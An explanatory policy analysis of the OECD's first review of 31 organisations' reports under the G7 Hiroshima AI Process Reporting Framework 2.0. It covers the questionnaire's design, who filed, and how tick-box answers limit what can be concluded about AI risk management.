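# The OECD's first analysis of company reports under the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework 2.0

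## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD questionnaire

On 23 November 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that researches policy and sets standards for its member countries, published a first analysis of what 31 organisations say they do about the risks of AI. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo wrote the post, *Inside AI risk management*, which gives their own views, not official OECD positions. It draws on public reports that companies and a few other bodies submitted between June and September 2026. The post is the first in a series, and a longer OECD study will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. Each report is a completed copy of the same voluntary questionnaire, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

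### The Hiroshima AI Process

The questionnaire originated with the G7, seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders meet every year. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly, the leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). By the end of that year, the process had produced a package with four parts, which the OECD (2024) lists as a report on generative AI, a set of guiding principles, a code of conduct and joint projects.

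The code is the part that companies can sign up to. In October 2023 the G7 issued it as voluntary guidance for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code of Conduct, or just the Code) contains no threshold of computing power, or any other test, for what counts as advanced. The G7 also presented it as a stopgap, for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Its core is a list of 11 actions. In shortened form:

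1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, before and after release.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment.
3. Report publicly on what systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses suit them.
4. Share information and report incidents responsibly, with other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Develop, apply and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
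6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Develop and deploy ways for users to identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research and investment that reduce risks to society, safety and security.
9. Prioritise AI systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education.
10. Advance international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
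11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 adds a few paragraphs of detail under each action, and those under Action 1 are the most specific. Developers should test, among other things, whether a system makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, whether it can find and exploit security holes, and whether it can copy itself or train other models. Much of the rest is loosely worded. "As appropriate" and "encouraged to" appear throughout the text, and organisations are to act "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". Two companies could follow the Code in good faith and do very different things, so an outsider would struggle to say whether either one complies. That is probably one reason the G7 ended up with a questionnaire about practices rather than an audit.

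The G7 had promised in the Code itself to work on "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable". Italy, which held the presidency in 2024, took this up. G7 ministers agreed in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024 to explore ways of monitoring the Code, and their working group on digital affairs then turned to the OECD to develop them, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD drafted a set of questions with help from businesses, academics and civil society groups. That summer 20 organisations in ten countries tried the draft, among them AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. (The pilot ended on 6 September. It began on 9 July by the overview's account, and on 19 July by that of the G7 ministers' joint statement in October.)

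The finished questionnaire, the Reporting Framework, came out on 7 February 2025, at the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and set 15 April as the date for the first reports. By the end of the year, the OECD had published 25 reports.

### Eleven actions, seven themes

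The OECD sorted its questions into seven themes rather than writing one question per action, and noted beside each theme the actions that theme covers. It has kept the same themes since 2025 but changed the questions a good deal. The table counts only the main questions, most of which have follow-ups.

| Theme | Actions of the Code | Questions, first version | Questions, HAIP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
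| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Organisational governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |
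| Total | | 39 | 31 |

(That HAIP 2.0, the 2026 revision, has 31 questions and the first analysis covers 31 reports is a coincidence.)

Action 7 is the simplest example of how the code maps to the questionnaire. It concerns content provenance, meaning marks or records, such as watermarks and signed metadata, that show where a piece of content came from. In question 27 of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an organisation states whether it uses such mechanisms and ticks which ones: hidden marks, visible labels, tools that detect hidden marks, or an industry standard such as C2PA. It then describes them in its own words. The OECD makes it optional to say whether anyone has tested the marks against removal or tampering, though this is arguably what readers most want to know.

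The questionnaire gives far more space to security, the subject of Action 6. Question 11 has five parts, on policy, technical controls, sensitive assets, insiders and a general description. The Code covers the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and Question 11 includes a closely matching tick-box for storing weights, datasets and algorithms in environments with controlled access.

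The questionnaire leaves out much of the detail in Action 1. The weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour that the G7 singled out appear in question 1 as examples within a single tick-box, for organisations that set capability thresholds and require extra safeguards once a system reaches them. Self-replication is not named. A company can tick the box without naming any danger it tests for, so anything readers learn about specific dangers will mostly come from the free-text follow-up, 1A, which covers how the organisation decides that a severe risk is "unreasonable".

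Some of HAIP 2.0 comes from outside the Code. The OECD took Question 20, on publishing statistics about how people use AI, from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a later set of voluntary pledges. A tick-box on testing in under-represented languages comes from the same commitments.

### What the answers consist of

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions, all but one with only an empty text box for the answer. The exception was a yes/no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Many items combined several questions. One covered the metrics an organisation uses to evaluate risk, the caveats on those metrics, who can report a vulnerability to the organisation, and whether it rewards people who do.

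There was no limit on length either. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from two Washington research groups, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted between 9 and 60 pages per report. They concluded that the open format let very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare. A free-text answer could contain very little. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, answered most questions by referring to a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. The company noted that it updates the hub with each model release, so the OECD's register keeps the references, but the text they refer to can change.

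A more serious problem with free-text answers is that omissions are ambiguous. For example, a 2025 report might not mention red teaming by outsiders, who test a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The company may never have arranged any, or the person writing the answer may not have thought to mention it.

The OECD launched HAIP 2.0 on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). Many of its questions now pair a list of tick-boxes with a text field. Question 2, on how organisations find risks before and after deployment, lists 17 practices to tick, plus "other". They include red teaming, both internal and by independent third parties, public benchmarks, impact assessments and automated monitoring. In the text fields that follow, the organisation explains who has the authority to deploy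 a system, what evidence and sign-offs that person needs, and how the organisation uses incident reports afterwards.

Tick-box lists make it possible to count answers. An empty box suggests that the organisation does not follow the practice, or at least that whoever filled in the form didn't know of it. But a list can also lead respondents to tick practices they would never have volunteered, such as "expert judgment" as a method of evaluation. If more organisations report a practice in 2026 than in 2025, the new form could account for some or all of the rise.

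Ticks are also coarse because, for several questions, the OECD tells respondents to tick whatever applies to *any* AI technology they develop or deploy, or to any of their products. A company that isolates one test environment out of fifty gives the same answer as a company that isolates all of them. A few of the boxes are hardly safeguards. Under copyright, an organisation can tick that it prepares data as part of a "transformative" process, or that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data. These terms come from the American legal argument over fair use, so readers learn from a tick which side of the dispute the company is on, but very little about how it protects anyone's work.

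#### Questions by role

Respondents begin by stating their role or roles. Model developers design, build and train AI models. Application developers build products or services on top of models. Deployers use AI systems in their own operations. The OECD marks which roles it recommends should answer each question. About two thirds of the questions are for everyone. The question on sources of training data is for model developers, and the question on how users learn that they are dealing with an AI is for application developers and deployers.

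The division is mostly sensible, but its treatment of question 3 is odd. This question, on whether an organisation can receive and share incident reports, is not among those the OECD recommends for deployers, although by the OECD's own definition they have day-to-day control of an application. Deployers may still answer it, and the OECD does recommend that they answer the questions on how they use and record incidents. The roles are part of an effort to bring in small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and firms that only use AI, which takes the Reporting Framework well beyond the developers of "the most advanced" systems for whom the G7 wrote the Code.

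#### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools and connected systems with limited human direction. The first version had no question about agents, but HAIP 2.0 mentions them in at least six places. Respondents can describe how they treat agents when they set risk thresholds (1A). They can also tick whether they look for risks from agents' abilities and from several agents interacting (2), whether they can interrupt a running agent or revoke its permissions (13), and whether they tell users when a system is acting on their behalf, for instance by making purchases or sending messages (26).

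In Question 14, the central one, an organisation states whether it develops or deploys such systems and, if so, whether it controls them through constraints on what the agent can do, human oversight, monitoring, or logging of its actions. A company can also tick "not currently implemented" to report that it has no controls, which few other questions allow so plainly. The categories are broad. A single box covers limits on which tools an agent may use, a sealed-off environment, lists of permitted resources and limits on the scope of each task, so a company with any one of these gives the same answer as a company with all four. Question 14 has no field for explaining how the controls work, so any explanation has to come from text answers elsewhere in the report.

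#### Tools and metrics

Most questions are followed by a field for the tools and metrics the organisation uses. Respondents can pick entries from the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, a public collection, or propose new ones. In Question 7, they name tools, metrics or practices for each of six stages in a system's life, from planning to monitoring in operation. This may be the most useful addition for an outside reader, who can look up a named tool and see what it can measure. The field does not cover what the organisation found when it used the tool.

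### From submission to delisting

The rules for taking part are in the frequently asked questions (FAQ) on the website of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A report goes through the following steps.

The OECD accepts reports from organisations based in an OECD member country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative that has partnered with the OECD), or in a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a 2019 standard. Eligibility does not depend on how large an organisation is or how advanced its AI systems are.

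The organisation fills in an online form, which the OECD says takes about three to four hours, depending on how readily available the information is. It must answer every question, though it can answer "not applicable" to many of them. It attests that everything in the report is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge at the time of submission. It must leave out confidential and proprietary information, which in practice limits how much a developer can write about, say, how it protects its model weights.

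The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, checks that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered all the questions, and that links and other supporting materials open. The OECD may also request further information that it does not publish. According to the FAQ, the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

The OECD checks that a link opens, but not that the linked document supports the answer. When an organisation ticks the box for a practice, the OECD does not verify that the practice exists, covers more than one product, or works. It also does not verify the descriptions in the text fields or judge whether the organisation follows the Code of Conduct.

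The OECD publishes each report in full, under the organisation's name, in a public register. Organisations can submit at any time, but the reports for the second and third quarters of 2026 all have a publication date of 2 October. The OECD's disclaimer on the register differs from the FAQ. In the disclaimer, the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions prior to publication" and that organisations alone are responsible for what they submit.

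Read literally, the FAQ and the newer disclaimer conflict, since staff can hardly confirm that an organisation has answered every question without some review of the submission. The two are consistent if "content" in the disclaimer means the substance of the answers and the formal checks involve only counting fields and clicking links. The checks may also come after publication, as neither text gives their timing. An older OECD disclaimer made organisations responsible for accuracy but didn't mention the absence of review or screening, so the OECD seems to have become more explicit about its distance from the reports. The FAQ and the newer disclaimer are consistent on the most important point, which is that no one at the OECD vouches for the answers.

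**The HAIP Brand.** An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire is added to a public list, the HAIP Brand, with its name, logo and report. The OECD says a listing neither endorses the organisation's practices or AI systems nor certifies that it complies with the Code. Filing a report also does not count as compliance with any other framework, although the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that many of the questions overlap with EU rules.

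**Renewal.** Organisations that want to stay on the list must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may request additional submissions in between. In its press releases, the OECD has only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand page if it is not based in an eligible place, has not completed the questionnaire for over a year, or does not respond in time to a request for an additional submission. Staff can establish all of these from their own records. The OECD may also remove an organisation that has acted inconsistently with its report or supplied information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge. Since the Secretariat does not examine the substance of reports, evidence of this would almost have to come from outside the OECD, such as from a journalist, a regulator, a court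 or an employee. The FAQ has no procedure for bringing a complaint and does not identify who would decide one.

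## Who filed the 31 reports

The OECD's public register gives the organisation's name, country and reporting period for each report. Of the 31 reports, 16 are listed under the second quarter of 2026, which in practice means June, and 15 under the third. The organisations that filed them include OpenAI, Google, the operator of the Paris metro, a preparatory school in Korea and a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees.

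| Country | Reports | Also filed in 2025 | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 9 | none | Artefact, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, OneTreck, RATP, Zaion |
| Japan | 7 | Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten | Ubie |
| United States | 6 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce | Felaris Global |
| Canada | 4 | TELUS | Cohere, League, OpenText |
| Germany | 1 | Data Privacy and AI | none |
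| India | 1 | Infosys | none |
| Korea | 1 | Fayston Preparatory School | none |
| Luxembourg | 1 | none | Criteo |
| Romania | 1 | MGOIT | none |
| Total | 31 | 16 | 15 |

G7 countries account for 27 of the 31 reports, but none came from the United Kingdom or Italy in either year. France went from no reports to nine, or ten with Criteo, an advertising technology company that began in Paris but is listed in the register under Luxembourg. Recruitment probably explains most of the French increase. The OECD launched HAIP 2.0 in Paris during France's G7 presidency, and French companies make up much of the list of pledges it published the next day.

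### Size and role

The OECD wanted more small organisations to take part. At the launch, its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said the simpler process would "in particular support small and medium enterprises", according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Of the 24 first-round reports available when Bogen and colleagues counted them, 18 came from large organisations (250 or more employees), three from medium-sized ones (50 to 249), none from those with 10 to 49 employees, and three from micro-enterprises (fewer than ten).

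Most of the returning organisations are large. In Bogen and colleagues' list of the 2025 reports, 12 of them are in the top size class, Fayston is medium-sized, and MGOIT and Data Privacy and AI are micro-enterprises. Infosys, which filed too late for that list, is one of India's biggest IT companies. Among the newcomers, RATP (the Paris transport operator), OpenText and Criteo each employ thousands of people. At least 16 of the 31 organisations are therefore large, and the true number is probably nearer 20, since others such as Cohere and Artefact are not small either. Smaller organisations have a bigger presence than in 2025, but large ones still filed most of the reports.

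The mix of roles has changed more than the mix of sizes. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI build general-purpose models and sell access to them, and a few of the Japanese companies, such as NTT and NEC, have their own language models. Cohere is the only obvious model developer among the 15 newcomers. Most of the others seem to build products on top of models or use AI in their own operations. Jus Mundi, for example, offers legal research, Malt runs a marketplace for freelancers, and League and Ubie work in digital health. *Governing agentic AI*, the second post in the OECD's series (Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, 1 December 2026), reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Some have a handful of internal research agents, while others have agent features across thousands of product releases.

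Any total counts each of the 31 reports equally, although the organizations that filed them vary widely. In its 2025 report, Google described testing its most capable models for self-proliferation and offensive hacking, while Fayston Preparatory School presumably has no such model to test.

### Who came back

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 filed again. The nine that did not are ABEJA, AI21 Labs (an Israeli model developer), Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education service. TELUS Digital's parent company, TELUS, filed both times.

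Not every organisation missing from this period was late. Organisations have to renew within 12 months, and Milestone, Amazon and ABEJA had filed between mid-October and mid-November 2025. None of them was due again by the end of September 2026, though all three were by the end of November. The other six were already past 12 months when the OECD launched the HAIP 2.0 form on 28 May 2026, but so was every organisation that had filed in the first spring. The register has 20 reports dated between February and 28 May 2025, so the OECD could not sensibly have enforced its renewal rule strictly.

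The OECD can fairly claim that interest has grown, since HAIP 2.0 drew 31 reports in its first four months and the first version drew 20 in a slightly shorter period. But nearly half of the organisations are new, so a practice could be more common in the 2026 reports than in the 2025 reports even if no company changed what it does. A comparison over time would have to follow the 16 organisations that filed twice, and even they answered a different set of questions the second time.

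### Pledges and filings

When the OECD launched HAIP 2.0, it published a list of 56 organisations, including Google, that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. By the end of November, 21 of them had done so.

Experience seems to have made a large difference. Of the 16 organisations on the list that had already filed in 2025, 11 filed again (69%), compared with ten of the 40 that had never filed (25%). The OECD has published nothing on why some organisations that pledged have not filed. One possible reason is that returning organisations have text to reuse and staff who know whom to ask, while first-time respondents may discover only after pledging that they have little written down.

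The 35 outstanding pledges include those of Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini, Sopra Steria, Zalando and the French model developer Mistral AI. Zalando's is a little awkward because its general manager for Western Europe, Laura Toledano, said at the launch event that transparency was the only way to keep customers' trust, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*.

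None of these organisations has broken a promise, though, because the pledge list has no deadline for filing and the OECD accepts reports at any time. Amazon and ABEJA both had reports less than a year old throughout the summer. Mistral AI, by contrast, has never filed a report.

Ten of the 31 filed without having pledged. They include Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi, so the list was a poor guide in both directions.

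### Which AI developers are missing

The register can be compared with an independent list of model developers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies, which a research centre at Stanford University scores on how much they disclose about their models. Three of the 13 filed with the OECD in 2026: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Amazon and AI21 Labs filed only in 2025. The remaining eight appear in neither round:

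- Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are Chinese
- IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Writer and xAI, which are American
- Mistral AI, which is French

The two Chinese companies probably cannot file, because China meets none of the OECD's conditions on where an organisation must be based. The other six are eligible but have not yet filed. Of those six, only Mistral AI was on the pledge list.

Meta, IBM and Writer did not file with the OECD, but each submitted a transparency report to Stanford CRFM for the same index. Anthropic has filed with the OECD twice but did not submit a report to Stanford, so the Stanford team prepared one on its behalf. Companies evidently choose where to disclose. The 31 reports still leave a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how the industry handles severe risks, because they include nothing from Meta or xAI, which both train large general-purpose models.

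### What a share of the 31 means

The first analysis and its sequel give many findings as counts or percentages of the reporting organisations. These figures accurately describe the 31 reports, but readers could easily mistake them for statistics about the AI industry.

One problem is that, with only 31 reports, each organisation accounts for 3.2 percentage points, so two or three extra reports can change a figure noticeably. For example, 26 organisations, or 84%, have agents. If the OECD had drawn the 31 organisations at random from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval around that figure would run from about 67% to 93%.

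Organisations chose whether to file, and those with something good to report had more reason to. The 31 reports are therefore not a random sample, and a confidence interval does not correct for that. In a hypothetical example, 40 out of 100 companies hire outsiders to attack their systems before release. If one in five of those companies files a report, and one in twenty of the rest does, there will be 11 reports, and eight of them (73%) will mention outside testing. That is nearly double the true share of 40%, even though every report is truthful. Nobody knows the actual filing rates, because nobody has a list of all the organisations that could have filed.

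Companies' public statements fit this pattern. Salesforce, which filed in both years and helped design the second version, explained its reasons in a post on the OECD's blog, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. It sells a platform for AI agents to businesses in Europe, the United States and Japan, and it hopes that a common format will spare those customers from preparing separate compliance documents for each place. Cohere sells to businesses and governments, and its vice-president for public affairs, Stéphanie Fink, told the audience at the launch that both need trust before they adopt a new technology, according to Alliancy.

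OpenText (2026) announced in a press release the day after the launch that it had joined. The company, which manages data for large organisations, mentioned its 120,000 business and government clients and linked its participation to its work on AI agents. The public could not read its answers until four months later, when the OECD published its report on 2 October. Firms that sell AI to cautious corporate buyers gain more from filing than the maker of a consumer app whose users are unlikely to hear of the OECD. Judging by their names, a couple of the smallest organisations advise on privacy or AI rules, and for them a published report also serves as a sample of their work.

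Self-selection does not necessarily raise every figure. Many of the newcomers do not train models, so the share of all 31 organisations that report, for example, a way of protecting model weights could well be lower than the share among leading developers. Such figures are better calculated as shares of the organisations to which the question applies. The OECD does this for several figures in its post on agents, using the 26 organisations with agents rather than all 31. This excludes irrelevant cases but leaves an even smaller group of volunteers.

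The reports are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is across the industry. If eight organisations describe the same safeguard in some detail, others can probably adopt it too.

### Reports since September

Four more reports appeared in the OECD's register in November 2026: from Odysai in France on the 2nd, Cognisant in Japan and SUHUL in the United States on the 10th, and By My Side Labs in Korea on the 19th. None of the four companies had filed in 2025 or was on the pledge list. Their reports bring the total under HAIP 2.0 to 35, but they came too late for the first analysis, and the post of 1 December also covers only the original 31.

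The OECD has also moved the deadline for its longer study. In June, its page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* listed a deadline of 1 September 2026, but the November post gave 15 January 2027. The OECD did not explain the change, though 35 unfulfilled pledges would justify it. If all 35 organisations filed in time, the study would cover at least 70 reports, twice the number filed under HAIP 2.0 by the end of November, and its percentages could differ considerably from those in the first analysis.

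## What the organisations report about managing AI risk

Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, writing in their own name on the OECD's blog in November, present the reports as evidence of how organisations put AI governance commitments into practice. The meaning of any total from the reports depends a good deal on the question the organisations were answering.

Of the 31 questions, 12 begin with a choice of yes, no or "not applicable", 15 consist mainly of lists to tick, two offer a single choice from a longer set of options, and two are tables to fill in. The questions on risk and security are mostly lists, while all but one of the yes/no questions come in the later themes, from transparency onwards. Long lists separate organisations to some extent, since few will tick everything. The yes/no questions probably separate them less. For example, few organisations that volunteer to report are likely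 to answer "no" when the OECD asks whether they train relevant staff in their risk policies (Question 22).

The questionnaire shows what organisations could answer, but not how many gave each answer. The OECD's second post gives counts for AI agents from the same 31 reports, and two of them show how much the type of question can affect the results. Of the 26 organisations with agents, 20 (77%) report specific practices for finding risks from what agents can do, a description that closely matches a tick-box in Question 2. Only eight (31%) describe assessments that also cover the tools, data and connected systems around a model. The form has no tick-box for such assessments, so this count presumably comes from free text.

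Assessing a whole system is harder, so it would probably be less common however the question was asked. But part of the gap may come from the form, which prompted organisations for only one of the two answers.

### Finding and testing for risks

Question 1 has boxes for four ways of classifying risks: an internal set of categories, capability thresholds, an outside framework, and consultation with outsiders. Every organisation must then explain in its own words when it would consider a severe risk unreasonable. The OECD accepts thresholds based on what a model can do or on how bad, widespread and reversible a harm would be. An organisation with no formal thresholds can describe the policies it uses instead.

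This is sensible for a form that both OpenAI and a school have to fill in, but it means that an organisation can give a full answer without having thresholds. Counting the organisations that do have them requires reading 31 texts and deciding what qualifies, and two careful readers could easily reach different totals.

Question 2, on how organisations identify and evaluate risks, uses a single list for the periods before and after deployment. Readers therefore can't tell from a tick for red teaming whether the tests took place before release, when the company could still have held the product back, or afterwards. Companies can clarify this in their text answer on deployment decisions (2A), because the OECD's examples of evidence for that answer include independent external testing.

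The definition of red teaming is a little odd. In a footnote, the OECD borrows one from the Trade and Technology Council, a forum of the EU and the United States, which concerns attacks "against an enterprise's security posture". Read literally, this covers hiring someone to break into a company's office network, but arguably not spending weeks trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. Most AI companies will surely use the broader meaning, but an organisation whose security department has run break-in exercises for years could report in good faith that it does red teaming, even if it has never tested an AI system.

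There is a separate box for "adversarial testing to detect technical vulnerabilities", so an organisation could tick two boxes for a single exercise. Scoring organisations by their number of ticks may therefore be misleading.

The framework also has a separate box for third-party red teaming, but the OECD doesn't define "independent". According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft has launched an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents to broaden research into priority risks. This looks like a serious effort to involve outsiders, though people could disagree about how independent testers are when the company set up the alliance they work through. A firm could also tick this box by paying a consultancy to attack its customer-service bot for two days.

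The OECD also asks whether any national AI safety or security institutes took part, once under third-party red teaming and again at the end of the list. The answer is yes or no, with no field for which institute took part, which model it tested or how much access it had, so a company could answer "yes" after one joint exercise on an old model.

Standards raise a similar problem. In Question 5, an organisation states whether it uses international standards to assess risks, helps to develop them, or both, and ticks the ones that apply. One box covers all standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC, and lists four examples. These include ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security in general, which many software companies adopted well before they had any AI products. A company that uses only ISO/IEC 27001 ticks the same box as one that uses ISO/IEC 42001.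 Another box is for the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. This treaty is addressed to governments, so it isn't obvious how a company would "use" it.

In Question 6, organisations report whom they work with on risks that could spread through society and the economy, marking each group as a standing or occasional partner. The first group in the table is the organisation's own employees, so a company can mark a partner without consulting anyone outside. The compulsory examples in 6A are a better guide to whether outsiders were involved.

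### Security and risk treatment

Tick-boxes should make omissions easier to interpret, but the OECD weakened this advantage by making them optional for two of the main security questions. Question 8 lists 15 precautions for testing AI systems safely, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet, capping its resources, or disabling the system's most consequential abilities during the test. Respondents can fill in the list in as much detail as they think appropriate, or skip it and describe their approach under "other". The same applies to the lists in Question 11, on cybersecurity.

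An unticked box in either question can therefore mean that the organisation doesn't take the precaution, or that it described the precaution under "other" instead. Counting only the ticks will miss precautions described under "other".

Smaller firms often use another company's model and have little control over how the provider secures it. Question 11 allows for this by letting organisations tick, in each of its four lists, that they have delegated "these responsibilities" by contract to a model or infrastructure provider. This option is on the same list as the controls, so if a company ticks both encryption and delegation, readers cannot tell who does the encrypting.

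How an analyst treats delegation can change a result considerably. Suppose that 18 of 31 organisations tick that they keep sensitive AI assets in access-controlled storage, nine tick only that they have delegated the job, and four tick neither. The analyst could correctly report that 58% of all organisations have the safeguard, or that 82% of the 22 that haven't delegated the job have it.

The box covers "model weights, datasets, and algorithms" together, so a company that has never trained a model can tick it because it restricts access to its customer data. Some of the 18 companies that would tick the box in this example might therefore not be protecting model weights. Readers can identify those that are only from the text in 11E, where organisations describe their main measures and which ones protect especially sensitive assets.

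The list on handling vulnerabilities (Question 12) resembles ordinary good practice in software security. It covers receiving reports, investigating them, writing and testing a fix, and looking for similar flaws elsewhere. These steps are well understood for conventional software but harder to apply to AI models, because a developer can rarely patch a model the way it would patch a line of code, and a fix for one harmful prompt may fail on a slightly different one. The OECD reasonably avoids this difficulty by counting "patches or other mitigations" together, but a ticked box doesn't show whether the mitigation worked.

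Question 13, on what organisations do after deployment, has only three options besides "other": monitoring, root-cause analysis (working out why something went wrong), and emergency controls on agents. The option "Conduct post-deployment monitoring" is so broad that almost any organisation with a live product could tick it. It could mean automatic alerts on every conversation, or an employee looking through customer complaints once a week.

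Readers can learn more from 7A, a compulsory text answer in which organisations describe their whole approach to managing risk, how often they review it and what kinds of events trigger a review. Readers can check an organisation's later conduct much more easily against a named trigger, such as a new model version or a serious complaint, than against a statement that it reviews its practices regularly.

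### What they publish

Outsiders can check the answers on transparency more easily than most others, because many concern public documents. In Question 15, an organisation states whether it publishes reports or technical documentation on its systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. If it ticks any type of content, the OECD asks for links.

In the same question, the OECD also asks whether the documents are clear to non-technical readers, but it provides one set of yes/no boxes for both parts. A company with thorough documentation that only engineers can follow therefore cannot answer accurately.

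A company can answer "yes" to the main question by ticking either summaries of red-teaming results, which few firms would publish lightly, or instructions for use, which come with most business software. It can also tick every type of document on the basis of one well-documented product. For this theme, the totals for each type of document are therefore more informative than the total for Question 15, and the links are more informative than either.

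Question 17 is probably the least informative in the theme. It is about whether an organisation publishes privacy policies that cover personal data, user prompts or AI outputs. Nearly every company with a website has a privacy policy, and many countries require one by law. If all 31 organisations answered "yes", readers would learn very little about AI. They could learn more by following the links to see whether a policy covers, for example, how long the company keeps users' prompts.

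Answers to Question 16, on how organisations share the results of risk evaluations, are harder to check. The options include public documents, reports to regulators and "protected information sharing", which means sharing in confidence. Organisations have good reasons for confidentiality, since a detailed account of how testers broke through a safeguard would help others do the same. But an organisation that shares everything with a government institute can tick the same box as one that once gave a business partner a brief summary, and the public can't see what either shared.

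Few of the 31 organisations train models, so any percentage for Question 18, on sources of training data, would be based on a handful of answers.

### Governance and incidents

At the launch of HAIP 2.0, Yasushi Masaki of the OECD said that companies were increasingly formalising their risk management, governance structures and internal controls. Alliancy reported that the OECD also saw significant differences in maturity and approach. These remarks predate the 31 reports, but they are a useful warning about this theme, because four of its five questions ask first for a yes or no, and a "yes" alone does not show those differences.

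In Question 21, organisations tick boxes to show who takes part in governing AI risk: the board, executives, senior managers, a committee or an independent advisory body. In a company with six employees, the founder may fill the first three roles alone, so three accurate ticks would look like three layers of oversight in a table. In a large company, a tick for the board might mean that it has a standing committee with the power to stop a release, or that it hears one presentation a year. The OECD seems to have anticipated this problem, since organisations must also state which bodies only advise, which decide, and who is finally accountable.

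Questions on incidents are spread across three themes. Organisations explain how they use incident reports after deployment (2B), whether they can receive reports from outsiders and share them (3), how they respond (12 and 13), and whether they document the steps they take (23). Together, the answers could give a decent picture of the process from the first report to the correction.

The reports don't show how often things go wrong. The OECD doesn't ask how many incidents an organisation had, how serious they were or how long it took to fix them. The form doesn't define "incident" either, so one company might log every wrong answer from a chatbot while another might count only data breaches. Without a shared definition, incident counts could make careful organisations look worse, since those that look hard for problems will find more of them. But without any counts, a company can describe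 an impressive procedure that it has never had to use, perhaps because nobody there would notice an incident.

For Question 3, organisations with a reporting mechanism mark which of 12 groups can always use it and which can use it only in some circumstances. The groups include users, researchers, auditors, the general public and, again, the organisation's own staff, although the main question is about third parties. "Always" for users could mean a dedicated form with a promised reply time or the general customer-service address. The OECD asks for public links or instructions for submitting a report, so an outsider can find out which it is.

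Question 23A may be the most revealing of the incident questions. Organisations describe how they keep records and use them for follow-up, and they can also state when an incident has to be reported to senior leaders or to people outside the organisation. It is a pity that the second part is optional, because readers learn more about an organisation from its rules on who is told of a problem, and when, than from knowing that it keeps a log.

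### Labels, research and social aims

In Question 26, an organisation ticks how it tells people they are dealing with an AI. The options range from a notice during the conversation to an FAQ page explaining where the company uses AI. These are hardly equivalent, because the FAQ page informs only people who open it. An organisation can use the optional comments to say that a mechanism is still in testing or only planned. Some ticked mechanisms may therefore not be in place yet, and readers can't tell which ones if the organisation leaves the comments blank.

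The next question, on watermarks and other marks of origin, has a "not applicable" option, which affects any percentage calculated from the answers. A company that uses AI to predict when machines will need repair generates no images or articles to label. It could reasonably answer "not applicable", but a less careful respondent might answer "no". A fair percentage would exclude such companies, so anyone calculating it must first work out which "no" answers came from companies that do generate content.

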